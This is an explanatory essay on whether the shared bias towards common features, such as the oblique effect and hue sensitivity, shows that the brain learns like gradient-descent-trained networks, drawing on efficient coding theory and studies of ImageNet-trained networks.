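# Gradient descent and learning in the brain: shared biases in what is represented, and the limits of the comparison

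## What it would mean for two learning systems to be alike

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by changing the weights. A brain also learns largely by changing the strength of the connections between its cells. Engineers choose the procedure that changes a network's weights. It is nearly always some version of gradient descent, which shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error fastest. Nobody knows the corresponding procedure for the brain. Yet both kinds of system become more sensitive to common features of their surroundings than to rare ones. For example, horizontal lines are more common than diagonal ones, and people notice a slight tilt away from horizontal more easily than the same tilt away from a diagonal. Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs show a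 similar pattern.

Whether this shared bias makes the two kinds of learning alike depends on what has to match. Answering that requires some terms from both fields.

### One step of gradient descent

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) gives the update as θ ← θ − η∇f(θ), where θ stands for all the weights,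 ∇f(θ) for the gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate.

A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the correct answer is 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the loss, measured as squared error, is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight goes up by 0.4, to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the loss 1.44. A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. The ideal weight is 1.5, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the steps get smaller as the weight approaches it. Large networks do the same with millions or billions of weights, and usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at a time (stochastic gradient descent).

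Slopes are harder to find in a network with layers. If a second weight follows the first, the input 2 passes through a weight of 0.5 and then a weight of 1. The output and the error are as before, but the slope for the first weight is now 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 × 2, where the extra factor of 1 is the value of the second weight. How the first weight should change therefore depends on the weights that come after it. Working out which connections should change, and in which direction, to improve the output of the whole network is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves this problem for layered networks. It passes the error back from the output layer by layer, multiplying by the weights on the way, so that one backward sweep yields every slope and takes roughly as much computation as running the network forward.

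Backpropagation and gradient descent are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. As García Fernández and colleagues stress, backpropagation only computes the gradient, and a separate procedure uses it to change the weights. The distinction matters for the brain because a system that cannot run backpropagation might still descend a gradient by finding the slopes through trial and error. In the one-weight network, nudging the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 4 to about 3.92, which gives a slope of roughly −8 without a backward pass. Doing this for each of a million weights takes a million extra runs, but the same review describes a heavily parallel version, DeepZero, that performs competitively with backpropagation on a standard image-classification task.

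Often many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them over others. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 2 and 1, and should output 5. Weights of 2.5 and 0 would work, as would 0 and 5. Gradient descent starting from zero changes the two weights in proportion to their inputs and stops at 2 and 1. The task favours none of these answers, so the preference for 2 and 1 comes from the learning procedure and the starting point. Such preferences matter a great deal in large networks, which can memorise millions of examples of random noise, so their architecture alone cannot explain what they extract from real images.

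### Synapses and representations

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). At most of these connections, called synapses, one cell releases molecules that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synaptic plasticity is the lasting strengthening or weakening of a synapse with experience, and neuroscientists widely regard it as the cellular basis of learning and memory. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed its best-known principle in 1949, that pathways grow stronger with use. In the simplest Hebbian rule, the change in a connection's strength is proportional to the activity of the sending cell times the activity of the receiving cell. This is a local learning rule because both quantities are available at the synapse.

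Unlike gradient descent, a Hebbian step doesn't use the correct answer. In the one-weight network, with an input of 2, an output of 1 and the same rate of 0.05, it raises the weight by 0.1 regardless of the correct answer, 3. Repeated steps raise the weight past 1.5, the value that would give that answer, and then without limit, which is why theories of Hebbian learning add some stabilising mechanism. Many also add a third factor, a broadcast chemical signal such as dopamine that indicates success or failure and determines whether a local change lasts. This makes the rule sensitive to error, though the same signal reaches many synapses at once.

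In both fields, a representation in the minimal sense is the pattern of activity with which a network or a brain area responds to an input. Its sensitivity to a feature is how much that pattern changes when the feature changes slightly. Neuroscientists agree on little beyond this. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, all but one of the researchers who replied accepted that a representation needs a neural component and something in the environment that goes with it, but they offered about as many definitions as replies. Some would also require that the rest of the brain use the pattern. *Decoding the Brain* questions the common inference that neural activity represents any information an experimenter can read out of it. The minimal definition is enough for comparing patterns of activity, but matching patterns do not show that two systems use them for the same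 purpose.

### Two uses of "statistical learning"

Psychologists use "statistical learning" to mean picking up regularities from exposure, usually without instruction, reward or any intention to learn. Much of the research concerns which events tend to follow others. *Discovering Words in Fluent Speech* (Thiessen and Erickson, 2013) gives the example of "helicopter". After "heli", "copter" is very likely, but many different words can follow "helicopter". An infant who tracks such transitions has a clue to where words begin and end, even though speech has no reliable pauses between them.

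The phrase can also describe a slower process, in which a sensory system becomes tuned to the features it usually encounters and so distinguishes common values more finely than rare ones. This slower tuning depends on how often a feature occurs, regardless of what came before it, and is the source of the shared bias.

The two kinds of regularity are easy to confuse because a frequent sound is also, on average, a predictable one. Luor, Dick and Holt (2026) separated them in *Expectation is jointly shaped by global and transitional probabilities*. Their listeners heard a short cue tone, then a target tone, and judged whether the target was long or short. The target's pitch did not matter for the task. In one experiment, both pitches were equally common as targets, but each cue predicted one of them on 75% of trials, and people answered faster when the prediction held. In further experiments,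 one pitch was the target three times as often as the other, and people judged the common pitch faster. The two effects were similar in size, and combining them did not produce a larger one. These results show that people track both regularities within a session of about 40 minutes. They are weaker evidence about slow tuning, which develops over years and affects how small a difference a person can detect rather than how quickly they press a key.

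Researchers have traditionally studied improvements in fine discrimination under a different name, perceptual learning. *A common probabilistic framework for perceptual and statistical learning* (2019) argues that recent findings cast doubt on the strict separation between perceptual and statistical learning, and proposes a single theory for both. The theory may be right, but evidence that a network and an infant learn the same transitions is not evidence about how either comes to see horizontals well, and the reverse is also true.

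### Outcome, course and rule

Two learning systems can be alike in outcome, course, or rule. They are alike in outcome if they end up with similar representations. They are alike in course if they learn the same things first, at comparable relative speeds, and respond the same way to changes in the training schedule. They are alike in rule if the same procedure determines how each connection changes. Comparisons of brains and networks often mix these three senses, but likeness in one does not guarantee likeness in another.

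Different learning rules can reach the same solution. Oja's rule is a Hebbian rule that limits the growth of the weights and uses no target or error signal. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) recounts that neurons trained with this rule come to align with the principal components of their input, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary, ordered by how much they vary. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear network trained by gradient descent to reduce its error in reproducing patches of natural images. Its weights also align with the principal components, so the learned directions alone would not show which rule each system had used.

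The agreement has limits. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, trained a small network to classify photographs with Oja's rule. It did poorly, although the same architecture did well under gradient descent, because classification depends on the labels and Oja's rule has no access to them. Two rules can also perform similarly because they make nearly the same updates. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a network trained with a local rule called e-prop kept a humanoid robot balanced in 100% of trials, compared with 98% for backpropagation through time, the version of backpropagation for networks with memory. But e-prop's updates pointed almost exactly along the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 for the recurrent weights, where 1 would mean the same direction.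 The result is therefore better evidence that a local rule can approximate gradient descent than that the choice of rule makes no difference.

One learning rule can also reach different solutions when the training data differ. Benjamin and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on ordinary photographs, then trained the same architecture by the same procedure on photographs with every hue shifted by 90 degrees around the colour wheel. The second network was most sensitive to correspondingly shifted hues. Someone who compared only the finished networks would find different representations and might wrongly conclude that the networks had learned in different ways.

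The course of learning reveals more about the learning rule than the end point does, at least in simulation. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) reports that a classifier could identify which class of rule had trained an artificial network from summary statistics collected during training. Repeated measurements of the activity of several hundred units seemed to be a good basis for doing this. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) shows more narrowly that the change in activity between early and late trials can reveal whether a simulated network learned from detailed errors or from reward alone, though only under some network settings. Both tests relied on a known list of candidate rules, and the brain's rule may not be on any such list.

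Hebbian-looking changes at a synapse do not rule out gradient descent, because Koplow and colleagues show that gradient descent with weight decay can produce a learning signal that resembles a Hebbian update. Engineers commonly add weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. Once training has nearly settled, the average change in a weight is close to zero, so the learning signal must on average push the weight away from zero as hard as decay pulls it back. A Hebbian update also pushes weights away from zero, so the two point in broadly the same direction, whatever rule produced the learning signal. In one example, the learning signal's cosine similarity with the Hebbian update was 0.93 in a network trained with strong decay and 0.05 without decay. The mathematical argument strictly applies near the end of training, but their experiments show the resemblance earlier too.

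### The claim and two easy mistakes

Benjamin and colleagues argue that if plasticity in the brain approximates the gradient of some task, populations of neurons will come to favour the strongest dimensions of their inputs, which could explain why perception is sharpest for common features. They call this a proof of principle. They chose gradient descent because it is arguably the simplest rule that works for learning in general, and they allow that the brain may use something more complicated. The bolder claim under examination is that the shared bias shows that the brain learns the way artificial networks do.

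The same outcome does not imply the same learning rule, because other explanations also predict that outcome. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, for example, sensory systems use limited resources to carry as much information as possible about the inputs they usually meet. The hypothesis explains the extra sensitivity to common features by noise or a shortage of neurons, without assuming any particular learning rule. The shared bias is evidence against rules that would not produce it, but it cannot distinguish gradient descent from other rules that would.

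Neurons are very unlike artificial units, but a difference in material counts against a likeness between two learning systems only if it changes what is being compared. Quanta Magazine quotes the historian of science Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 model behind artificial neurons "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems, and reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers to reach the complexity of one biological neuron. But the same article describes work by the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team, who found that quite different artificial networks can have similar activity, which can also resemble activity in the brain. The difference in material often may not change the outcome or course of learning. It matters far more for the learning rule, because a synapse can follow an error gradient only if some physical signal brings it the information, and whether any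 signal does so depends on the cells and their wiring.

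## Why people see common orientations more finely than rare ones

The best-studied case of the shared bias is the oblique effect, people's finer perception of tilt near horizontal and vertical (the cardinal orientations) than near the diagonals (the oblique orientations). To measure it, an experimenter shows an observer two striped patches, asks which is tilted further clockwise, and varies the difference between them. The discrimination threshold is the smallest difference the observer detects reliably, for instance on 75% of trials. Thresholds are lowest near the cardinals and highest near the obliques. Other animals show the effect too. In *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning*, mice choosing between striped patterns on a screen did better with cardinal patterns than with oblique ones.

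Cardinal (horizontal and vertical) edges are also the most common. Coppola, Purves and colleagues (1998), in *The distribution of oriented contours in the real world*, analysed a large library of digitised scenes and found this pattern indoors, outdoors and in natural settings. The proportions vary from place to place. *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences Generated by Movements* reports that the horizon was by far the most prominent orientation in images of an open field. In a forest, the horizon was only about as prominent as vertical contours, and all other orientations were much stronger than in the field.

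### Recovering what an observer expects

The link between how common an angle is and how finely people see it could be a coincidence. One experiment tested the link by using people's errors to infer how common they implicitly take each orientation to be. Five observers compared the average tilt of two arrays of small striped patches. In clean arrays, every patch had the same tilt. In noisy arrays, the tilts varied around their average with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. With clean arrays, all five observers had lower thresholds near horizontal and vertical. Noisy arrays raised the thresholds and weakened this oblique effect, presumably because the variation among the patches swamped the observers' own internal noise.

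In the informative trials, observers compared a clean array with a noisy one. They saw the noisy array as closer to the nearest cardinal orientation (vertical or horizontal) than a clean array with the same average tilt. The difference reached 12 degrees at angles between the cardinals and the diagonals, and disappeared at the cardinals and diagonals themselves.

Researchers can use a Bayesian model of perception to estimate an observer's expectations from such errors. In this model, the observer combines a noisy measurement with a prior, an internal estimate of how common each orientation is, and relies more on the prior when the measurement is poorer. The experimenters estimated the measurement noise from trials in which observers compared two clean arrays or two noisy ones. They then searched for the smooth prior that made the observers' choices between clean and noisy arrays most probable.

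The recovered priors peaked at horizontal and vertical, and their peaks and troughs were close to those of the distribution of orientations in photographs of natural scenes. The model predicted the pooled choices even better when the experimenters replaced the recovered prior, which had six adjustable parameters, with the photographic distribution, which had none. Because the photographs played no part in recovering the prior, these results are good evidence that human perception reflects the statistics of natural scenes. This conclusion assumes that people combine evidence in roughly the Bayesian way.

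The oblique effect, the advantage for cardinal orientations, concerns fine discrimination of simple patterns and does not extend to every visual task. *Human Visual Processing of Orientation in Broadband Stimuli* (Hansen, 2004) used natural scenes and visual noise, which contain detail at many scales, instead of simple lines or stripes. People detected oblique content best and horizontal content worst. *Oblique stimuli are seen best (not worst!) in naturalistic broad-band stimuli* suggests that this "horizontal effect" helps the visual system discount the horizon, so that objects stand out. Detecting oriented content is a different task from telling two angles apart, and a visual system could discount a common orientation while still registering small changes in it.

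### Sensitivity, Fisher information and thresholds

To connect thresholds with neurons, suppose neuron i responds to an edge at angle θ with average activity fᵢ(θ). The sensitivity of a group of neurons is the sum of their squared slopes, Σᵢ(dfᵢ/dθ)². If one neuron's average activity changes by 3 units per degree and another's by 4, their combined sensitivity is 9 + 16 = 25.

A real neuron responds differently each time the same edge appears, and sensitivity does not account for this noise. Fisher information, written J(θ), measures how precisely the noisy responses specify the angle. It equals sensitivity when the noise is Gaussian, independent between neurons and of unit variance. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* describes Fisher information as the inverse of the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate. For the two neurons above, that variance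 is 1/25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. If the noise variance rises to 4, Fisher information falls to 6.25 and the standard deviation doubles to 0.4 degrees, but sensitivity remains 25.

Fisher information also depends on the noise that neurons share. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* gives the general formula for a linear readout, J = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, where f′ is the list of slopes and Σ is the matrix of noise variances and covariances. Two neurons with slopes of 1 and independent unit noise have a Fisher information of 2. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, it drops to about 1.33, because averaging the two responses cancels less of the noise.

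The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of Fisher information, so quadrupling the information halves the threshold. *Discriminating Natural Image Statistics from Neuronal Population Codes* derives this relation for large populations of neurons and notes that it holds whatever percentage of correct answers defines the threshold. Benjamin and colleagues used the relation in reverse, inferring the human sensitivity pattern from the inverse square of measured thresholds, and compared that pattern with the one in artificial networks. Strictly, this method gives Fisher information, which reveals the pattern of sensitivity only if the noise is much the same at every angle.

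### How a limited code should treat common angles

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed the efficient coding hypothesis in 1961. Information in this hypothesis means a reduction in uncertainty. In *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues take the limit on the code to be the metabolic energy that neural activity uses. They derived a network of simulated spiking neurons from this principle and found that it shared several properties with cortical circuits, including a balance between excitation and inhibition. This makes an efficient code more plausible as a biological design, but how finely the code should represent each angle depends on exactly what is limited.

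Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, assume an upper limit on the total firing activity of the neurons. If the code carries as much information about the stimulus as this limit allows, the square root of Fisher information is proportional to frequency:

√J(θ) ∝ p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the probability density of angle θ in the environment. The threshold is proportional to 1/√J, so it should be proportional to 1/p(θ). An angle twice as common should have half the threshold.

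The range of angles can be divided into just-noticeable steps, each as wide as the local threshold. The number of steps is proportional to the sum of √J over the whole range. Concentrating the neurons' tuning around some angles makes the steps narrower there and wider elsewhere but doesn't change their number, so the resource limit amounts to a fixed number of steps. Learning which step an angle falls in is most informative, on average, when all the steps are equally likely, just as a yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. Each step should therefore cover the same share of the edges the animal meets, which makes the steps narrower where edges are common.

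Calculus gives the same answer. When noise is weak, maximising the information means maximising the integral of p(θ) log √J(θ) while the integral of √J(θ) stays fixed. Adding a little √J at an angle brings a gain of p/√J per unit. At the best allocation, this ratio must be the same at every angle, because otherwise moving some √J from one angle to another would increase the information.

For example, let the density of orientations be p(x) = (2 − cos 2x)/(2π), with x running from 0 to π radians. This density has a single peak, unlike real orientation statistics, which peak at both cardinals. It is 3/(2π) at the most common angle, π/2, and 1/(2π) at the rarest, 0. The most common angle is therefore three times as frequent as the rarest and, by the law, has nine times the Fisher information and one third of the threshold. Suppose the limit allows 90 steps across the 180 degrees. An even code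 would make every step 2 degrees wide. The efficient code makes them about 1.3 degrees wide at the most common angle and 4 degrees wide at the rarest, because using more steps for common edges leaves fewer for rare ones.

Wei and Stocker modelled real orientations with a curve on which cardinals are twice as common as obliques. They spaced identical model neurons evenly along a scale on which every orientation is equally common, then converted that scale back to degrees. This made neurons near the cardinals more numerous, by a factor of about 1.5, and more narrowly tuned. Recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys and cats show a similar ratio. Wei and Stocker chose the average tuning width to fit the recordings, so only the variation around that average tests the theory. *Unequal representation of cardinal and oblique contours in ferret visual cortex* (Coppola, White and colleagues,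 1998) found a smaller imbalance using a different measurement. In 25 adult ferrets, cardinal contours activated on average only 7% more of the exposed visual cortex than oblique ones. However, cortical area doesn't capture differences in tuning width, which also affect thresholds.

The exact square-root law also depends on what the code is assumed to optimise. If Fisher information were proportional to frequency itself, the threshold for the rarest angle in the example would be about 1.7 times that for the most common, instead of three times. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* uses the statistics of the small differences between the two eyes' images to argue that the best-fitting optimisation criterion changes from one stage of processing to another. The prediction that common features are coded more finely is therefore more secure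 than any particular ratio of thresholds.

All of these versions raise the question of why information should be the goal. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, point out that Shannon's theory treats all bits as equally valuable, whereas some are far more useful to an animal than others. They propose that an animal should keep the information about the past that best predicts the future. Their evidence for efficiency comes from a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. When the range of speeds in the stimulus changes, the neuron rescales its responses by the factor that maximises the information it transmits.

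### Errors away from and towards common angles

People discriminate more finely between angles near the common ones, but their judgements there can still be inaccurate. They tend to see a clean pattern that is tilted slightly from vertical as tilted further than it is. This seems to contradict the Bayesian model, in which expectations should draw the estimate towards vertical. Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, show that a Bayesian observer with an efficient code should often make this error.

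The unequal steps explain why estimates shift towards the rare side. Say an edge's angle is 1.5 degrees from the next step on the common side and 3 degrees from the next step on the rare side. Noise in the brain makes the response fit both neighbouring angles equally well, and each step covers the same share of edges in the world, so the two angles are equally likely. An observer minimising the squared error in degrees averages them, and the average of −1.5 and +3 is 0.75 degrees towards the rare side. The prior pulls the estimate towards the common angle, but the lopsided uncertainty created by the code has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

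For modest internal noise, Wei and Stocker derive the bias as b(θ) ≈ C·d/dθ[1/p(θ)²], where C is a positive constant. As θ moves away from a common angle, p falls and 1/p² rises, so the bias points away from the common angle. Because the threshold is proportional to 1/p, the bias is also proportional to the slope of the squared threshold. *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability* (Wei and Stocker, 2017) develops this link, which experimenters can test without knowing how common each stimulus is. *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability* (Morais and Pillow) derives the same relation from a much larger family of efficient codes that includes the one that maximises information, so the relation does not single out one kind of efficient code.

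External noise, such as scatter among the patches in an array, spreads the evidence symmetrically in degrees, so it adds no further bias towards rare angles. But it widens the range of angles that fit the evidence, which gives the prior more influence and draws the estimate towards common angles. This explains why the noisy arrays looked closer to the cardinals than the clean ones. That experiment measured only the difference between the two, so both could have looked farther from the cardinals than they were, the clean ones more so. Experiments that compare a test pattern with a noise-free reference find errors away from the cardinals, and these errors shrink as external noise grows.

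In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) asked whether a single system could learn both errors. They trained an artificial network to reconstruct striped patches, most of them oriented near the cardinals, from images with varying amounts of noise. When the images were noisy, the reconstructions shifted towards the cardinals. Adding noise to the network's internal code shifted the estimated angles away from the cardinals, and more noise produced a larger shift. The network did not start with a prior, but Jeon and colleagues added the internal noise after training and chose the rule that turned its outputs into a single estimate. Their result shows that learning can supply a suitable code and prior, but it does not show that the brain acquires them in the same way.

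It can be hard to decide which kind of noise an experiment has changed. Wei and Stocker treat lower contrast as increasing internal noise, because neurons respond more weakly to faint patterns, but Jeon and colleagues list low-contrast images under external noise. The theory predicts opposite shifts for the two kinds of noise, so the same result can seem to confirm or contradict it depending on how the noise is classified. The strongest tests vary the scatter in the stimulus directly.

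### Tests in the brain and beyond vision

If the square-root law holds, a plot of inverse thresholds should have the same shape as a plot of frequencies. In *Representation of environmental statistics by neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli compared inverse thresholds for orientation with the distribution of orientations in natural images. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* extends this comparison by estimating Fisher information both from people's judgements and from activity in the first three areas of the visual cortex. Both estimates peaked near horizontal and vertical and resembled the distribution of orientations in photographs. The match with the neural data was qualitative, so it supports the general pattern better than the exact square root.

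The same study attributes an illusion in which a pattern's surroundings change its apparent tilt to a shift of coding resources that depends on those surroundings. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* applies a similar idea to how perception changes after prolonged viewing of one orientation. If these accounts are right, the allocation of coding resources depends partly on the immediate context, as well as on slow tuning to the environment as a whole.

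*Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* applies the theory to touch and lifting. A small object feels heavier than a larger one of equal weight, and an object's apparent material also affects how heavy it feels. The model links these errors to the slope of squared discriminability, as for orientation, so people should discriminate weights best where the illusion disappears, which an earlier experiment had found. The model also predicts that the weight that produces no illusion is the most likely one for an object of that appearance. This prediction has not been tested.

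These tests examine the code adults end up with. A similar imbalance could arise without any limit on resources if learning stopped before rare features were represented as well as common ones.

### Experience and inheritance

A learner is exposed to these statistics almost from birth. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites recordings from babies' viewpoint in which cardinal edges already predominate at three weeks of age, and the proportions are stable by about 25 weeks. It also describes classic experiments on kittens raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens behaved as if blind to the orientation they had never seen, and an unusually large share of their orientation-selective neurons preferred the one they had seen. Years of normal vision afterward did not remove this neural bias.

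Some people experience a milder version of this experiment as they grow up. Astigmatism blurs some orientations more than others, and people who grow up with it uncorrected can have lasting difficulty seeing the blurred orientations, even after they get glasses. In 1973, Annis and Frost reported that Cree people from northern Quebec, who had grown up around tents and lodges with contours at many angles, had a weaker oblique effect than Canadians raised in cities. Surroundings may explain the difference, but the two groups differed in more than the contours they had seen, and the strength of the oblique effect also varies widely among people raised in similar built environments.

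Babies born with dense cataracts provide a more direct test of the role of vision, because they see almost no patterns until surgeons remove the clouded lenses. Even when the operation comes months after birth, their acuity starts at about a newborn's level and then improves with visual experience, so sharp vision needs patterned input as well as time. This evidence concerns general acuity, though, not the oblique effect. To show that the advantage for cardinal orientations is learned, a study would have to find it missing when sight begins and then track its growth.

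Other evidence suggests that the oblique effect is partly inborn. It is present in 12-month-old infants, although they have already spent a year looking at mostly cardinal edges. In the array experiment, the observers' priors matched natural scenes better than built ones, which hints at tuning over a much longer period than one lifetime in modern surroundings. But the effect continues to strengthen from childhood into adulthood, so inheritance is unlikely to explain all of it. The kitten experiments are compatible with either an inborn or a learned preference, because an inborn one might also need normal visual input to survive.

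Natural selection, as well as learning, could have tuned the human visual system to the edge orientations our ancestors saw most often. Any part of the oblique effect that is inborn for this reason is not evidence about how synapses change with experience.

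## Trained image networks show the same pattern

It is hard to separate the contributions of experience and evolution to the oblique effect in humans, because nobody can raise a child in a world rotated by 45 degrees. An artificial network starts from random weights, and an experimenter can choose every image used to train it. Two groups used this control to test whether training on photographs is enough to produce the human pattern. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, trained many copies of one type of network. Benjamin and colleagues (2022) studied more types of network and a second feature, colour. Together, the two studies established that networks trained on photographs show the human pattern.

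### Sensitivity layer by layer

Both groups used ImageNet, which contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained on it learns to classify the object in a photograph, without being required to report an angle or a colour. Benjamin and colleagues examined three such networks, which they downloaded already trained. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The third, a vision transformer, divides the image into square patches and combines information across them, largely without convolution.

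The researchers tested each network with Gabor patches, striped patterns that fade out towards the edges. They calculated each layer's sensitivity to a slight tilt of the stripes. The software that computes gradients for training can also calculate this sensitivity, by finding the slope of the activity with respect to the angle instead of the slope of the loss with respect to a weight. They averaged the results over ten positions of the stripes so that the results would not depend on where the stripes fell.

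All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, and the peaks were more pronounced in deeper layers. Changing the details of the Gabor patches made little difference. The peaks and troughs fall in roughly the same places as in the human curve, but the study did not fit one curve to the other.

The networks have this bias even though they lack the internal noise and shortage of units that usually explain it. A trained network responds identically every time it receives the same image, and its internal layers have more units than the image has pixels.

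### What the controls rule out

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether the design of the networks could make them favour the cardinals by itself. Untrained copies, with the same architecture but random starting weights, showed no such pattern. But an architecture might have a bias that appears only once training has changed the sizes of the weights. So they also shuffled the weights within each array of the trained networks, which keeps the values but scrambles their arrangement. This destroyed the pattern, which must therefore depend on how training arranges the weights.

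Neither control shows that the content of the photographs matters, since training on any images might favour the cardinals. The group therefore retrained some of the networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, which turns horizons and tree trunks into diagonals. They kept the original training procedure, so that only the images differed. The retrained networks lost sensitivity at the cardinals and gained it at the obliques, which shows that image statistics have a causal effect. However, they kept some of their extra sensitivity at the cardinals, which were no longer the most common orientations.

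Benjamin and colleagues traced one source of this remainder to pooling, a step that replaces each small square block of values with a single summary. In some networks, such as the older AlexNet, neighbouring blocks overlap. Suppose pooling adds up the values in blocks three pixels wide, and each block starts two pixels after the previous one. Every second row and every second column then belongs to two blocks, so a pixel counts once, twice or four times depending on its position.

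A long horizontal line has an average count of 3 per pixel if it lies on a shared row and 1.5 if it doesn't. A slight tilt makes it cross both kinds of row, which moves the average to about 2.25, a change of 0.75. A diagonal line averages 2.5 or 2, depending on its position, so a slight tilt changes its average by only 0.25. The pooling step's total output is therefore more sensitive to tilt near horizontal, and by the same argument near vertical, whatever images the network has learned from. Many networks keep the largest value in each block instead of the sum, but the square grid still treats rows and columns differently from diagonals.

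This account may be incomplete. The untrained networks showed no cardinal pattern, so if the architecture contributes to the bias in those designs, it must do so in combination with trained weights. Orientation is also a difficult feature to use for this test, because the pixel grid's axes are horizontal and vertical, which are also the most common orientations in photographs.

### Colour as a cleaner test

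Because a pixel grid has no preferred colour, Benjamin and colleagues repeated the analysis with images of a single uniform colour, varying only the hue (its position around the colour wheel). These images contain no edges, so the layout of rows and columns should not matter. In the colour scheme they used, HSV, each degree of hue changes just one of the red, green and blue values, always by the same amount, when saturation and brightness are fixed. The raw input is therefore equally sensitive to every hue, and any unevenness must arise inside the network.

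To find out which hues were common, the researchers counted the strongly coloured pixels in the ImageNet training photographs in one-degree steps of hue. ResNet18's sensitivity to hue followed these counts in each layer. When they retrained the same architecture with every hue shifted by 90 degrees, its sensitivity shifted to match. This is the clearest evidence in the study that how common a feature is in the training images determines how sensitive a network becomes to it.

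The comparison with people is weaker for hue than for orientation. Benjamin and colleagues inferred human sensitivity from CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different, rather than measuring thresholds. People should easily tell apart neighbouring hues that lie far apart in CIELAB. The inferred peaks in human sensitivity roughly matched the network's. But human colour vision also depends on the light-sensitive pigments in the eye, and a colour wheel has room for only a few peaks, so a rough match could have other causes.

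### Twelve networks, three sets of photographs

Networks that start from different random weights can end up with different representations, but Benjamin and colleagues showed results for single networks and computed no statistics across training runs, partly because training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. For the same reason, they did not retrain the vision transformer on altered images. Its peaks at the cardinal orientations are therefore only known to correlate with image statistics, whereas there is evidence that image statistics cause the peaks in the convolutional networks.

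Henderson and Serences had already addressed part of this problem by training twelve VGG-16 networks from scratch, four each on upright photographs, photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and photographs rotated by 45 degrees. The 22.5-degree rotation is particularly useful because it moves the most common orientations away from both the rows and columns of the pixel grid and its diagonals.

The researchers faded each photograph into a grey background outside a central disc, so that its frame added no straight edges. They left out the random flips and changes of scale that engineers normally use in training, to keep the orientation and level of detail of the originals. Using a bank of oriented filters, they confirmed that the most common orientations had moved as intended. These choices may have reduced accuracy somewhat, and the networks' top five guesses included the correct category only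 about 60% of the time.

To test the networks, Henderson and Serences filtered photographs so that each contained only a narrow range of orientations. Each of the four test sets had 8,640 images, 48 for every whole degree from 0 to 179. A unit's response to a given orientation varied because images with that orientation still differed in other ways. Henderson and Serences treated this variation as noise and used it to estimate each layer's Fisher information. They first ignored any variation that units share, then found a similar pattern when they included it, using a compressed version of each layer's activity.

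Their index of bias compares the information near the orientations of interest with the information at a baseline angle between the cardinals and the obliques:

bias = (J_peak − J_baseline)/(J_peak + J_baseline)

An index of 0 means there is as much information at the peak as at the baseline, and 0.5 means there is three times as much. In a pretrained VGG-16, the index was close to zero in the first four layers and then rose steadily with depth. In the deepest layer, the index was more than five times as large as in untrained networks, which had only a weak cardinal bias.

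In the twelve networks trained for the study, information about orientation was highest near the orientations most common in their training photographs. More units preferred those orientations, and these units tended to have the narrowest tuning, much as in recordings from the visual cortex. For all three sets of photographs, the bias in nearly all middle and deep layers was significantly larger than in untrained networks.

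In both studies, training produced the bias, the bias moved when the images were rotated, and it was stronger in deeper layers. The results differ in how completely it moved. Henderson and Serences found biases of similar size for rotated and upright photographs, whereas Benjamin and colleagues found that some cardinal sensitivity remained after rotation. The pooling blocks in VGG-16 don't overlap, which removes one source of cardinal bias, and the grey surround removed the straight edges of the frame. The studies also used different test images and measures. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither study varied them one at a time.

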